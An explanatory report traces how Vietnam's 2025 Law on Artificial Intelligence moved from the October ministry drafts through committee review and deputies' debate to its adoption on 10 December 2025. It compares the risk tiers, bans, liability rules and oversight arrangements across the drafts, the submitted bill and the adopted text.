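# Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence in the National Assembly: Review, Debate and Vote, 2025

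## How Vietnam makes a law, and the AI bill the Government submitted

On 10 December 2025 Vietnam's National Assembly passed the Law on Artificial Intelligence, No. 134/2025/QH15, the country's first standalone law on AI. The adopted law has 8 chapters and 35 articles and has been in force since 1 March 2026.

LuatVietnam, in *Law on Artificial Intelligence 2025, No. 134/2025/QH15* (2025), and VGP, the Government's portal, in *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), have published English translations of the law. The law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, in *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* (2026), traces many of the law's concepts to the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, which grades AI systems by risk and places heavier duties on the riskier ones.

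### From ministry to vote

The executive controlled the text of the bill until the Government submitted it to the National Assembly. The Ministry of Science and Technology wrote the drafts and ran the public consultation. The Ministry of Justice then carried out the appraisal (*thẩm định*), a legal check that comes before submission. *Vietnam's Law on AI expected to be issued* (Bảo, 2025) reported on 10 November that the Minister of Science and Technology, Nguyen Manh Hung, had signed the Government's submission on the Prime Minister's authority.

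The National Assembly's Standing Committee, its permanent leading body, examines a bill before the full Assembly does. A specialised committee writes a formal assessment of the bill, called the verification report (*thẩm tra*). For the AI bill, this was the Committee for Science, Technology and Environment. Deputies hear the Government's submission and the verification report, discuss the bill in small groups and then debate it in plenary. The bill is then revised, and the full Assembly votes on the revised version.

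The AI bill went through all of these Assembly stages in one session, the 10th of the 15th Assembly, which ran from 20 October to 12 December 2025. The Standing Committee took it up on 17 November, according to Việt Nam News' *NA Standing Committee debates draft Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The minister presented it to the full Assembly on 21 November, and the plenary debate was scheduled for 27 November. Deputies had 19 days between the presentation and the vote. The drafters had planned for a single session since at least October, when the drafts ended with a line recording adoption at the 10th session, with only the day and month left blank.

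### Why a second law so soon

Vietnam already had rules on AI when the ministry began consulting. Chapter IV of the Law on Digital Technology Industry, No. 71/2025/QH15, which the Assembly had passed in June 2025, deals with AI. *Vietnam's draft AI law racing toward regulation with EU inspirations*, by the law firm Baker McKenzie, describes these as initial provisions on AI systems, among the first of their kind in the region, due to take effect on 1 January 2026. The ministry moved to a separate AI law before that date.

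The bill's drafters said AI raised urgent questions of governance, ethics and safety that existing legislation did not yet fully cover, Việt Nam News reported. The Government also wanted to put the viewpoints of the Party and the State into law, create a favourable legal setting for innovation, and protect national interests, human rights and "digital sovereignty", according to Đại biểu Nhân dân's *Lawmakers discuss governance framework tailored to AI sector* (2025). Adoption would also bring some prestige. Ho Duc Thang, who heads the ministry's National Institute of Digital Technology and Digital Transformation, told Bảo that it would place Vietnam among the first countries with a specialised AI law, alongside the EU, South Korea and Japan.

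The October drafts suggest a more practical reason. They were as much industrial policy as regulation, and much of their content would have fitted poorly into one chapter of another law. They provided for a national network of data centres and high-performance computing, a national database for AI, a state AI development fund, vouchers to help small businesses pay for AI services, and a talent programme. In the later of the two drafts compared below, 15 of the 56 articles concern infrastructure, the market, skills and related support.

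Both drafts had an odd timetable. They were to take effect on 1 January 2026 and repeal the AI provisions of the Law on Digital Technology Industry the same day, which was when those provisions were due to begin. Yet the new bans would have applied only after 12 months, and the duties for high-risk systems only after 18. High-risk systems already in use would have had a further 24 months to comply. The adopted law also replaces the earlier provisions, but it starts two months later than the drafts proposed.

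### The October drafts

The ministry accepted public comments until 20 October, according to Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam draft AI law for consultation released* (2025). During that time the draft went from version 2.0, dated 6 October, to version 5.0, dated 10 October. Both versions bear the heading of the National Assembly of Vietnam and the title *Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), which means "Law on Artificial Intelligence". The appraisal by Vietnam's Ministry of Justice, No. 497, *Báo cáo thẩm định dự án Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), is dated 18 October, too early to include comments that arrived on the last two days of the consultation. The Government of Vietnam submitted the bill on 7 November with No. 1039, *Tờ trình dự án, dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025).

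Versions 2.0 and 5.0 are four days apart and have the same number of articles, but they differ on points that matter to anyone who builds or sells AI systems.

**Scope.** Article 1 of both drafts covers the research, development, provision, deployment and use of AI systems. It also covers state management, the Vietnamese legal term for government policymaking, regulation and supervision in a field. Both drafts apply to foreign organisations whose activities affect people in Vietnam, but version 5.0 has stricter rules on local presence than version 2.0. A provider is whoever puts an AI system on the market or into use under its own name or brand. Version 2.0 required a foreign provider of a high-risk system to appoint a representative in Vietnam. Version 5.0 required that provider to set up a legal entity or appoint an agent, and also required foreign companies with medium-risk systems to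 name a legal representative or contact point.

Versions 2.0 and 5.0 of the draft both exempted in-house training, research, development and testing, but on different conditions. In version 2.0, the work had to be internal and not yet aimed at marketing a product or releasing it widely to the public. In version 5.0, it had to be entirely internal, have no effect on users, third parties or the outside environment, and take place before anything was supplied to the market. A bank that tested a credit-scoring model in-house on real loan applicants could have argued for the exemption under version 2.0, but under version 5.0 any effect on the applicants would have ruled it out.

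The later draft widened a separate exemption for systems developed or used solely for scientific research and development, by dropping "solely" and adding training. Both drafts also excluded systems made only for defence, security, intelligence and government cryptography.

Article 3 of version 2.0 defined an importer as a person or organisation based in Vietnam that brings in a system under a foreign name or brand, and made the importer responsible for checking the system before distribution. Distributors were the others in the supply chain who sell, lease or give access to a system. Version 5.0 deleted both definitions but still referred to importers in two articles. Article 11 required the importer or provider to classify a system before it went on sale, and Article 24 dealt with the recognition of foreign assessments.

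**General-purpose models.** These are models that can perform many kinds of task and serve as the basis for other systems, as large language models do. Articles 21 to 23 of version 2.0 required their providers to keep technical documentation, adopt a policy for complying with intellectual property law and inform the businesses that build on the model about its abilities and limits. Models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large effects that spread through the economy or across borders, carried extra duties: adversarial testing, continuous monitoring, incident reports and cybersecurity. A model could fall into this group in any of three ways:

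- the computation used to train it exceeded a threshold set by the Government
- it had a significant actual impact in Vietnam, judged for example by its number of users
- the National Committee on AI designated it.

Articles 20 to 22 of version 5.0 kept the extra duties and the power of designation, and placed more duties on providers of ordinary models, who had to assess risks, publish basic information about the models and make generated content identifiable as AI output. Version 5.0 dropped the specific duty to have an intellectual property policy. It also dropped an article that let providers use compliance with an approved voluntary code as evidence that they had followed the law.

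The later draft also barred businesses that build on someone else's model from citing that model to escape or reduce their own liability. It gave authorities the power to suspend a systemic-risk model, or to withdraw or ban it from the Vietnamese market. Open-source models had lighter duties in both versions, unless they posed systemic risk or a business used them to supply a high-risk system under its own name.

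Article 10 sets out four risk levels in both drafts, with nearly identical definitions of medium and low risk. Version 5.0 removes harm to "morality" and "culture" from the definition of unacceptable risk. Version 2.0 let the Prime Minister ban further systems by decision and permitted controlled research on banned systems, but Version 5.0 omits both provisions. It forbids marketing or using such systems in any form, and its list includes harmful manipulation, social scoring that leads to unfair treatment in unrelated settings, the exploitation of vulnerable groups, facial databases built by unlawful scraping, dangerous fake content and systems directed against the State.

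The two drafts set different checks for high-risk systems. Version 2.0 relied by default on later control, meaning checks once a system is in use. It required prior control, meaning checks before release, only for systems on a list that the Prime Minister would issue. Providers of other high-risk systems would assess their own systems and keep the records. Version 5.0 required every high-risk system to undergo a conformity assessment, which confirms that it meets the law's requirements, before going on the market. A designated body would assess some systems and issue certificates, while providers would assess the rest themselves and be responsible for the results. The Prime Minister would decide which systems belonged to which group, so the burden on a given business still depended on a list that had not yet been issued.

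Version 5.0 also limited the controlled trial, a supervised test of new technology that can lead to lighter legal duties. A trial could last up to 24 months, with one extension of up to 12 months, and could not replace formal certification. Successful participants could still use shortened procedures.

Both drafts created a National Committee on AI under the Prime Minister, with the Ministry of Science and Technology as its standing agency and the lead agency for regulation. Version 2.0 reserved at least 30% of the committee's seats for members from outside the state. Version 5.0 still included experts and businesses but set no fixed share for them, and it also gave the committee the task of resolving overlaps of authority between ministries.

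### The submitted bill

The submitted bill had 8 chapters and 36 articles, according to Đại biểu Nhân dân. That was 20 articles fewer than version 5.0. Ninh (2025), in *Developing the Law on Artificial Intelligence*, calls the bill a flexible framework law, one that sets principles and leaves much of the detail to later regulation.

The four tiers remained after the cut. The table compares their definitions and main consequences in version 5.0 with what VietNamNet reported about the bill when the minister presented it.

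| Risk level | Systems covered in version 5.0 | Main consequence in version 5.0 | Consequence in the submitted bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Could do serious, irreparable harm to human rights, national security or public order, or serve acts that the law forbids | Ban on marketing and use | Ban on development, distribution, deployment and use |
| High | Could do significant harm to life, health, lawful rights or important public interests | Registration, conformity assessment, activity logs and human oversight | Provider classifies the system and notifies the ministry |
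| Medium | Could deceive, confuse or manipulate users who do not realise that they are dealing with AI | Duty to inform users and label content; registration optional | Provider classifies the system and notifies the ministry |
| Low | All other systems | Voluntary standards | Provider classifies the system |

The bill extended the ban to development, whereas the October drafts had concentrated on marketing and use. It also required providers of medium-risk systems to notify the Ministry of Science and Technology, while registration would have been optional under version 5.0. In both cases, providers classified their own systems before release and were responsible for the accuracy of the classification, so the ministry would initially depend on their judgement.

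The Hanoi Times' *Vietnam moves to ban harmful AI systems over safety risks* adds that the Government's proposed bans covered systems that could impersonate people or seriously harm users' lawful rights. Providers would have to label AI-generated or altered content that could make viewers think simulated people or events were real. The bill also included incentives for research, investment and training, and a national AI ethics framework.

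The bill treated damage caused by high-risk systems as damage from a "source of extreme danger", a category of Vietnamese civil law under which providers and operators may owe compensation even when they are not at fault. Version 5.0 of the draft had already done this, but it exempted a provider or deployer (a business using the system in its own work) that could prove it had taken all the required risk-management measures. For the submitted bill, VietNamNet mentions only the exemptions in civil law.

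The bill also set maximum fines, which the October drafts had left to the Government. The maximum administrative fine was 2 billion dong (about US$75,800) for organisations and 1 billion for individuals. For serious violations, an organisation could be fined up to 2% of its revenue in the preceding year, and for repeat offences, according to VietNamNet, up to 2% of its global revenue. The percentage exceeds the fixed maximum once annual revenue passes 100 billion dong (about US$3.8 million), so the fixed maximum was the larger penalty for small start-ups.

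## What the committees and group discussions objected to

The Assembly's Standing Committee debated the bill on 17 November 2025, ten days after the government submitted it. The Assembly's leaders supported the law and its four risk levels, but were concerned about how it would fit with other laws and how ministries would share the work. The Committee for Science, Technology and Environment made a longer list of requests.

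### The Standing Committee on 17 November

Tran Thanh Man, the chairman of the National Assembly, asked for a law with four "pillars": room for innovation, protection of human rights, management by level of risk, and international cooperation that preserves Vietnam's control over its data. The list comes from *The Law on Artificial Intelligence must ensure four key pillars* (2025), published by the Vietnam Journal of Science and Technology (VJST), which belongs to the ministry that drafted the bill. Almost any of the autumn drafts could have met those aims. Man also made more specific requests. He wanted stronger protection for personal data, no overlap with the laws for particular sectors, and consistency with the Cybersecurity Law, the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, and the UN cybercrime convention that countries had signed in Hanoi on 25 and 26 October.

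Man also said that ministries would have to work together, because no single ministry could be responsible for cybersecurity and online safety. Tran Quang Phuong, a vice chairman of the Assembly, asked for one mechanism that would set out the Government's coordinating role and each ministry's duties. He wanted risk rules that Vietnam could apply in practice. He also warned, according to the state broadcaster VOV, that overuse of AI tools could affect how people, especially children, think.

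Nguyen Thanh Hai, who chairs the science committee, presented its assessment, No. 4439, dated the same day as the debate. The Hanoi Times reported that the committee asked, among other things, for clearer quantitative or qualitative criteria for sorting AI systems by risk. Providers would classify their own systems, so loose criteria could let two companies put similar products in different tiers. A quantitative threshold, such as the number of users, is easy to check but misses a system that gravely harms a few people. A qualitative description of the harm would cover that system but leave more room for dispute.

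Le Minh Hoan, another vice chairman, closed the debate by praising the drafters and the committees for their work under time pressure. The Standing Committee agreed to send the bill to the full Assembly. Hoan asked the Government to incorporate comments from the Standing Committee, the Ethnic Council and the other committees, and said the drafting agency would be fully responsible for the revised text. Four days later, the bill still had 36 articles, and Hai repeated several of her committee's requests to the full Assembly.

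### The verification report

Hai presented the verification report on the morning of 21 November, after the minister introduced the bill. Her committee supported the bill's main policies and its form as a framework law. It found most of the provisions suitable for the early stage of AI in Vietnam, according to Anh Huy's *Proposal to add regulations prohibiting the use of AI to manipulate elections*.

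The committee wanted the law to speak of "harmonising" management and promotion where the Government had written of "balancing" them. According to VJST's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it reasoned that the two are not opposing goals, since transparent and effective management is the foundation of sustainable development. But on 17 November the committee had itself described the kind of trade-off that "balancing" usually means, saying that overly strict management would slow development and weaken competitiveness, while overly loose management would let risks get out of control. The committee thought the wording would shape how the drafters designed every policy, but changing the word would not settle how much paperwork an official should demand from a hospital that buys diagnostic software.

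According to VJST, the committee found the bill's scope broad and feared it would overlap with existing laws, such as those on data, the digital technology industry, and science and innovation. Ninh also lists the Civil Code and the laws on cyberinformation security, intellectual property and digital transformation. The committee wanted the drafters to clarify how the bill related to the rules for education, health care, transport and the media, and to a pending intellectual property bill that raised the question of copyright in AI-generated works.

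The AI bill could overlap with the Cybersecurity bill, which was before the Assembly in the same session. On 31 October the Committee for National Defence, Security and External Relations asked for the Cybersecurity bill to ban using AI to fabricate, edit or spread falsehoods, according to Việt Nam News' *Ban on AI misuse in draft Cybersecurity Law proposed at NA meeting* (2025). Three weeks later the science committee asked for the AI bill to ban harmful AI fakes. If the Assembly adopted both bans with different wording or penalties, one forged video could fall under two laws.

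Some members proposed that the AI law serve only as a foundation and that each sector's law have its own chapter on AI. Others expected even a framework law to need amending before long. The committee asked the drafters to finish the implementing decree promptly so that the law would not take effect with gaps.

### Wider coverage and lighter paperwork

The committee asked for provisions on intermediaries so that the law would cover more of the businesses between a developer and a user. It also mentioned the risks from platform providers and foundation models, also called general-purpose models. The definitions in version 5.0 of the October draft (VIBonline, *DU THAO LUAT TRI TUE NHAN TAO*, 2025) help to explain the concern. An online marketplace that only carries other companies' AI products does not brand them as its own, as a provider does, or use them in its own work, as a deployer does.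 The definition of a provider also excluded anyone who released a model as open source for non-commercial purposes, so the maker of a free foundation model could fall outside it.

The committee also asked for rules on training, research, development and internal testing, arguing that a high-risk system can cause a serious technical incident or a cybersecurity problem even if an organisation uses it only internally. Version 5.0 had exempted in-house work only if it had no outside effects. A developer can't be sure beforehand that a test will meet that condition, because an accident could have outside effects.

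The committee objected to the bill's rather detailed requirements for technical documentation and activity logs before a system went into operation. According to Anh Huy, it argued that these would raise compliance costs, slow innovation and make Vietnam less attractive to investors. It asked the Government to cut such requirements and rely much more on control after systems were in operation, through technical standards, inspections and investigations.

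These requests are hard to combine. Internal testing takes place before release, so rules for it would add to what a company must do before launch. The rules could stay light if, for example, they required a developer to isolate a dangerous system and report accidents, with little other paperwork. Control after release also requires records, because an inspector looking into a wrong diagnosis needs documents and logs to find out whether the model failed or the hospital misused it. But the committee objected to records that a company had to have ready before launch, so a duty to keep logs once the system was in use would largely avoid that objection.

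Another request, from Hai, was for a separate section on AI in training, research and innovation, which the bill lacked. She was concerned with research that uses AI rather than research to develop it. Her examples were designing proteins and discovering new materials, where AI can produce results that people could not reach by traditional methods. Such a section would also extend the AI law further into matters covered by the Law on Science, Technology and Innovation, and the committee wanted to avoid overlaps with that law.

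The committee wanted the bill's chapter on databases to include a principle that data for AI must be accurate, sufficient, clean, up to date and shared. It argued that scattered data would hold back research and development. It also asked for mandatory principles to protect national AI infrastructure from hijacking and leaks. Sharing data makes that protection more important, because a breach of a common platform can expose more data than a breach of one agency's files.

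### Liability, jobs and labels

The committee argued that AI can repeat a human error on a larger scale, and that the legal liability of AI itself is still disputed worldwide. After an accident, the provider, deployer, user and integrator (a business that builds AI into a larger system) could each blame the others. The committee therefore wanted principles for dividing responsibility among them, including foreign providers of cross-border services. It also wanted the law to distinguish between intentional fault, unintentional fault, and errors that were unforeseeable or caused by technical limits.

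The bill already settled part of this with its no-fault rule for high-risk systems, which VietNamNet described. A patient injured by such a system could claim compensation without proving intent or carelessness, so the committee's distinctions need not affect that right. They would matter for dividing the cost between the provider and the hospital, for setting fines, and for systems outside the high-risk tier. But if the drafters also excused companies from paying compensation for unforeseeable errors, the no-fault rule would protect injured people much less.

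The committee also asked for principles for assessing AI's effects on employment, privacy, culture and ethics, with particular attention to vulnerable groups. Ninh reported that where an application could lead to mass layoffs or replace low-skilled workers, the committee wanted retraining and help in moving to other jobs. The four risk levels are poorly suited to this because they sort systems mainly by the harm they could do to people's safety and rights and to the public interest. Software that safely does the work of many clerks could therefore fall in the lowest tier. A duty to retrain would fit employers or the State better than providers, who may not know whom their customers will dismiss.

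The committee agreed with the Government that images, video, audio and text that AI generates or edits should carry a label, so that users can recognise such content and authorities can trace violations more easily. It wanted reasonable criteria and exemptions, and suggested "invisible labels" for televisions, refrigerators and washing machines with built-in AI, to keep costs down. An invisible label can help an inspector, but it does not inform the user. That hardly matters for a washing machine, which does not produce content that could deceive anyone, but it would matter for a television that could generate or alter pictures. An exemption for all household appliances would cover such a television too.

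### The group discussions of 21 November

Deputies discussed the bill in small groups on the day of Hai's presentation. Việt Nam News' *Lawmakers to debate bills on AI, technology transfer, high technology on Friday* (2025) listed the discussions for the afternoon, but VNA's *Bill lays legal groundwork for responsible AI development* (2025) placed them in the morning. The deputies strongly supported having an AI law.

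To Ai Vang, a deputy for Can Tho, argued that Vietnam needed the law to reach targets in Party resolutions. These included a top-three ASEAN ranking in the Global Innovation Index, a digital economy worth about 20% of GDP and at least five world-class digital technology companies. She also wanted the law to follow international and regional norms so that Vietnam could cooperate with other countries. Apart from the point about norms, her argument had little bearing on how strict the provisions should be.

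Lo Thi Luyen of Dien Bien province was worried about children using AI. She said some countries set a minimum age of 13 for access, while others, including some of Vietnam's neighbours, have no such rule. She cited media reports of children who befriended AI or even "married" it, and asked the drafters how the law would deal with the problem. The bill banned systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of groups such as children, but a child can become attached to an ordinary chatbot not designed for that purpose. An age limit would cover such chatbots, but to enforce it companies would have to check users' ages and perhaps collect more of the personal data that Man wanted the law to protect.

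Nguyen Thi Tuyet Nga of Quang Tri province made the most detailed criticisms reported in Việt Nam News' *National Assembly sets legal framework to guide responsible AI growth* (2025). Like the science committee, she wanted clearer definitions to separate AI research from the activities that the Law on Science, Technology and Innovation covers. She praised Article 24, on human resources, for dealing with AI education from school to university, but asked for more policies to attract Vietnamese and foreign experts to teach and do research, and to let people move between universities and businesses.

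Nga's main institutional objection was to the National Committee on AI. The bill described it as an interagency body that would direct and coordinate AI strategy, with the Ministry of Science and Technology as the lead agency for carrying out the work. Nga said the bill did not make clear the committee's legal status, functions, powers, structure or way of working. It also did not authorise the Government to settle these points by regulation, as a framework law can. She asked the drafters to show why Vietnam needed the committee and how it would fit with the Party's policy of streamlining the state apparatus.

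The Standing Committee's debate offers some support for a coordinating body, because Man and Phuong had both wanted ministries to work together under clear arrangements. AI also concerns hospitals, banks and schools as much as the science ministry. Version 5.0 had tasked the National Committee with resolving overlaps between ministries. But the committee could struggle to make a ministry accept its decisions unless its powers were defined, and giving it strong powers would add another layer above the lead ministry.

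The committee also mattered to businesses because, under version 5.0, it could designate a general-purpose model as a systemic risk, which brought extra duties for the provider. If the committee kept such a power, a provider would need to know its legal basis and how to challenge the decision. According to Baker McKenzie, the October plan had allowed six months, until 1 July 2026, to set up the committee. Others shared Nga's doubts. *The draft Artificial Intelligence Law is to be adjusted* (Nam Anh, 2025) later listed the National Committee among the matters that many deputies wanted the drafters to clarify.

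### Banned systems and banned acts

Nga also called it a significant omission that none of the bill's 36 articles specified prohibited acts. She proposed a separate article on them to prevent misuse, protect human rights and support fair competition. According to Ninh, the science committee had asked the drafters to "expand" the list of prohibited acts, implying that the bill already had one. The two descriptions differ because of how the bill dealt with unacceptable risk.

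The bill banned all AI systems in the unacceptable-risk tier, from tools for unlawful activities to those that created fake content dangerous to national security. VietNamNet called this a "prohibited list", which readers could easily mistake for a list of prohibited acts. Because the bill banned systems, the ban would apply to someone who forged a video of an election candidate with an ordinary video generator only if the generator itself belonged to that tier. Nobody else could then use the generator, even for its many lawful purposes.

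In Anh Huy's account, the committee's position was closer to Nga's, and Hai proposed *adding* provisions on prohibited acts that would apply to users as well as organisations. The acts included political incitement, violations of national security, vote manipulation, and the creation of fake images or videos for fraud, insult or division. The committee hoped the provisions would help authorities identify violations early, from research through to use.

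A list of prohibited acts would also have made the ban on systems clearer. The banned categories included systems for prohibited acts, but the bill did not list these acts, so a developer would have had to search other laws to find out what they were. The adopted law does specify prohibited acts, including the use of fake or simulated people and events to deceive, according to Phạm in *Strictly prohibit the use of AI to impersonate people to deceive*.

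## The plenary debate, the revisions and the vote of 10 December

The National Assembly scheduled its plenary debate on the AI bill for 27 November 2025 and passed a revised text on 10 December. The adopted law omits the submitted bill's National Committee on AI, "unacceptable" risk level and maximum fines. The minister addressed the removal of the National Committee in his report to the Assembly on the day of the vote, but press accounts of that report contain no explanation for the other two changes.

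### The debate of 27 November

The AI bill shared the day's agenda with an amended investment law and a law on thrift and waste. At 14:30 Đại biểu Nhân dân, the Assembly's own newspaper, still described deputies as "set to discuss" the three bills. Its article outlines the AI bill but names no one who spoke on risk classification, state management or innovation, and includes no reply from Minister Nguyen Manh Hung. The evidence for what deputies said in plenary is therefore limited and indirect.

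Nam Anh wrote on 9 December that many deputies wanted the bill to be clearer on five matters: the AI fund, the National Committee, vulnerable groups, the effects on employment, and AI in educational programmes. The article does not link these requests to a particular sitting, so some may date from the group discussions of 21 November. Risk classification is not on the list, although that part of the bill changed a good deal before the vote.

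The adopted law is fairly specific about the fund and education. Article 22 describes a non-profit state fund outside the budget, lists what it may finance, and requires it to avoid duplicating other state funds. Article 23 puts basic AI content into the compulsory school curriculum.

Le Minh Hoan, the Assembly vice chairman who had closed the Standing Committee's debate, called the bill "pioneering". According to Nam Anh, he wanted deputies to approach AI with neither fear nor complacency, and asked the Government to study the deputies' opinions and keep the law consistent with existing legislation. His remarks were compatible with either a strict or a lenient law.

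The Assembly's library has filed two successive drafts of the bill with the session's proceedings, as Quốc hội's *Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo lần 1, 2* (2025). The Government also reports on how it handled deputies' comments. It issued such a report on 1 December for a deposit insurance bill in the same session, according to State Bank of Vietnam's *Quốc hội thông qua Luật Bảo hiểm tiền gửi (sửa đổi)* (2025). For the AI bill, the reasons reported in the press come from the minister's report on 10 December.

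### The minister's report of 10 December

Hung told the Assembly that there was broad agreement that the law was urgent. According to VietnamPlus' *NA passes first-ever Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), his report described control over AI's input data through data management, over the use of AI through legal and ethical rules, and over its results through accountability.

The drafters also drew on the EU and South Korea for the strict safeguards on high-risk systems, and their measures to promote AI were similar to Japan's. VietnamPlus does not say which articles were influenced by which country. The foreign models help explain why the law contains both safeguards and subsidies, but not why the drafters accepted one deputy's request and left out another's.

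The adopted law includes all the promotion measures in the report: top-tier incentives, controlled trials, the AI fund and vouchers for start-ups. The Ministry of Science and Technology's *First-ever Law on Artificial Intelligence approved* (2025) describes the trials as an environment in which certain legal liabilities do not apply. Article 21 is narrower. It lets the authorities waive, reduce or adjust a company's duties under the AI law based on a trial's results, but it does not release the company from compensating anyone the trial injures.

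The minister reported that the drafters had dropped the proposal for an independent National Committee on AI and would centralise oversight under the Government, with the Ministry of Science and Technology as lead coordinator. The word "independent" is surprising, because the October drafts placed the committee under the Prime Minister and made the ministry its standing agency. VietnamPlus's summary of the report gives little of the reasoning for the change. Nguyen Thi Tuyet Nga, the deputy for Quang Tri, had questioned whether the committee fitted the Party's policy of streamlining the state apparatus. Removing the committee met her objection, but no available account shows that her speech was the cause.

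Tran Quang Phuong, a vice chairman of the Assembly, had asked for one mechanism that set out who does what. Article 30 makes the ministry the lead agency, answerable to the Government, and requires other ministries to coordinate with it. It does not list each ministry's duties or provide a way to settle disputes between them. Version 5.0 of the October draft had assigned such disputes to the National Committee.

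According to the report, the drafters avoided fixed lists of technologies and rigid risk classifications because they did not want the law to become obsolete. Article 13 instead lets the Prime Minister issue a list of high-risk systems and update it in "real time", without the Assembly having to amend the law. Tran Thanh Man, the Assembly's chairman, had similarly said in November that Vietnam should build, review and upgrade its rules as it learned, according to VJST (2025).

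The science committee had asked for clearer quantitative or qualitative criteria. Article 9 gives qualitative ones: the effect on human rights, safety and security; the field of use; and the number of users and scale of impact. It sets no numerical thresholds and leaves the details to the Government. A flexible list can keep up with the technology, but deputies had to vote on the high-risk rules without knowing from the law which products those rules would cover.

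VietnamPlus also reports that conformity assessment would apply only to high-risk systems on the Prime Minister's list. However, Article 13 of the adopted text requires an assessment of every high-risk system before use. The Prime Minister's list includes a narrower list of systems that a registered or recognised body must certify, and providers may assess other high-risk systems themselves. The two accounts agree only if a system must be on the main list to count as high-risk, but Article 9 defines high risk by possible harm and does not include that condition.

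### What happened to the other requests

The minister's report helps explain the first two rows of the table. The remaining rows come from comparing the requests with the adopted law, so they show the outcomes but not the drafters' reasons.

| Request | Outcome in the adopted law | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Justify and define the National Committee | No committee; the ministry is the focal body | 30 |
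| Clearer criteria for risk levels | Qualitative criteria, no numerical thresholds | 9 |
| An article on prohibited acts | Included, with six clauses | 7 |
| A ban on using AI to manipulate elections | No mention of elections; general bans may apply | 7 |
| Fewer records before release | Records still required, but only as far as assessment and later inspection need them | 14 |
| Rules for intermediaries | No such role in the definitions | 3 |
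| Rules for internal testing | No exemption, but no separate rules either | 1 |
| A separate section on AI in research | No section; two clauses on research | 6, 18 |
| Principles for dividing liability | Deployer compensates first for high-risk systems used properly | 29 |
| Accurate, clean and shared data | General requirements on quality and connection | 17 |
| Lighter labelling for household appliances | No exemption; the Government sets the form of labels | 11 |
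| Assessment of job losses, and retraining | No provision | None |
| A minimum age for users | No age limit; a ban on exploiting children's vulnerabilities | 7 |

The bill still had four risk levels when Hung presented it on 21 November, according to VietNamNet's *AI law draft sets out strict penalties and fake content warnings*. Article 9 of the law drops the unacceptable level and keeps the other three. The systems that The Hanoi Times listed under unacceptable risk reappear almost item by item in Article 7: systems for illegal acts, for deception with fake or simulated people and events, for exploiting vulnerable groups, and for fake content that endangers security.

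The bill had banned certain kinds of AI system. Article 7 instead bans developing, supplying, deploying or using a system for a prohibited purpose. It also bans exploiting or hijacking any AI system to break the law. Someone who uses an ordinary video generator to make an unlawful forgery can therefore breach Article 7 even though the generator itself is legal. These changes meet Nga's request for an article on prohibited acts and the committee's request for bans that also apply to users.

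However, the ban on deception covers only deliberate and systematic deception that seriously harms people's rights or interests, so a single fake video might fall outside it. The authorities would then have to rely on the general ban in the same article or on another law. Anh Huy reported that the committee had asked for explicit bans on using AI to manipulate votes and elections, but Article 7 does not mention these or social scoring, which was on version 5.0's list of bans.

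It is unclear when the drafters wrote Article 7. Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Artificial Intelligence including measures regarding prohibited acts was introduced* (2025) dates a text with nearly the same opening clause to 27 November, which would mean the change was made before or during the plenary debate. But the tracker also dates the bill's introduction to 27 November, six days after the minister presented it, and may have listed the final wording under an earlier event.

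On the morning of the plenary debate, Việt Nam News still listed the bill's maximum fines. Article 29 of the adopted law contains no amounts and leaves the rules on administrative fines to the Government, as the October drafts had done. No request for this change was reported from the committees or the group discussions. The change gave the Government more freedom to set penalties, and companies could not work out their maximum fine from the law alone.

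The committee wanted provisions on intermediaries, such as platforms that carry other companies' AI products. Article 3 defines developers, providers, deployers, users and affected persons, but not intermediaries. A platform has duties only if it fits one of these roles, for example by selling a system under its own brand. The ministry's notice of adoption mentions the responsibilities of cross-border AI service platforms, but the law has no article on platforms. The closest provision, in Article 14, requires foreign providers of high-risk systems to have a lawful contact point in Vietnam and, for systems that need certification, a commercial presence or an authorised representative.

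The law also omits the special duties that the October drafts had placed on general-purpose models with systemic risk. It mentions general-purpose and foundation models only in its provisions on state support and infrastructure. Its definition of a developer is wide enough to include a company that trains such a model, but the general duties on developers are much lighter than the testing and monitoring the drafts had required.

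Quốc hội's *Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), version 5.0 of the October draft, exempted in-house work with no outside effects. Article 1 of the adopted law exempts only AI activities that solely serve defence, security or government cryptography, so the law covers internal research and testing, as the committee wanted. Most of the detailed duties, however, apply to systems going into use. A laboratory's main obligations are therefore the general ones on safety and serious incidents, and a ban on using research or testing as a cover for illegal acts.

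Nguyen Thanh Hai, who chairs the science committee, had asked for a section on using AI in training, research and innovation. The adopted law instead has a clause in Article 6 on research ethics, fraud and plagiarism, and one in Article 18 that commits the State to promoting AI for scientific analysis, simulation and technology design. Nga had asked for definitions distinguishing AI research from activities under the Law on Science, Technology and Innovation, but none of the eight definitions in Article 3 does this.

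The law eased companies' paperwork less than the committee had proposed. Providers of high-risk systems must still keep technical documents and activity logs, and the systems must still undergo a conformity assessment before being put into use. However, Article 14 limits the records to what the assessment and later inspections require, and it protects source code and trade secrets when a provider explains its system to the authorities.

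The submitted bill applied the no-fault liability rule for a "source of extreme danger" to high-risk systems. The adopted law drops the phrase. If a high-risk system causes damage despite proper use, the deployer compensates the injured person and can then recover the money from the provider or developer if their agreement allows it. The law does not include the committee's proposed distinction between intentional fault, unintentional fault and unforeseeable technical error.

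The law did least to meet the requests that the committee and deputies had made on behalf of workers and parents. Article 23 covers training people to work in AI but not retraining people whom AI replaces. Article 27 requires impact assessments only from public bodies that operate high-risk systems or systems with significant effects on rights, social fairness or the public interest. A private employer that replaces its clerks with software has no duty to assess the effect on them. The ban on exploiting vulnerable groups protects children, and AI in education must suit learners' ages, but neither rule sets the minimum age that Lo Thi Luyen of Dien Bien had raised.

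### The vote

The 15th National Assembly adopted the law on 10 December 2025, at its 10th session, according to the law's closing formula. *National Assembly approves Vietnam's first AI law* (Hạ Chi, 2025) reports that the vote took place in the afternoon. Of the 434 deputies who voted, 429 were in favour.

Hạ Chi and VietnamPlus both give the result as 90.7%, which is a share of all deputies, including those who did not vote. The 429 votes in favour are 98.8% of the 434 cast, but 90.7% of about 473 deputies. The figures for the other laws in the table give the same total, and VietnamPlus describes the percentage for the Cybersecurity Law as a share of "the total deputies".

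| Law | In favour | Taking part | Share of those taking part | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence | 429 | 434 | 98.8% | 90.70% |
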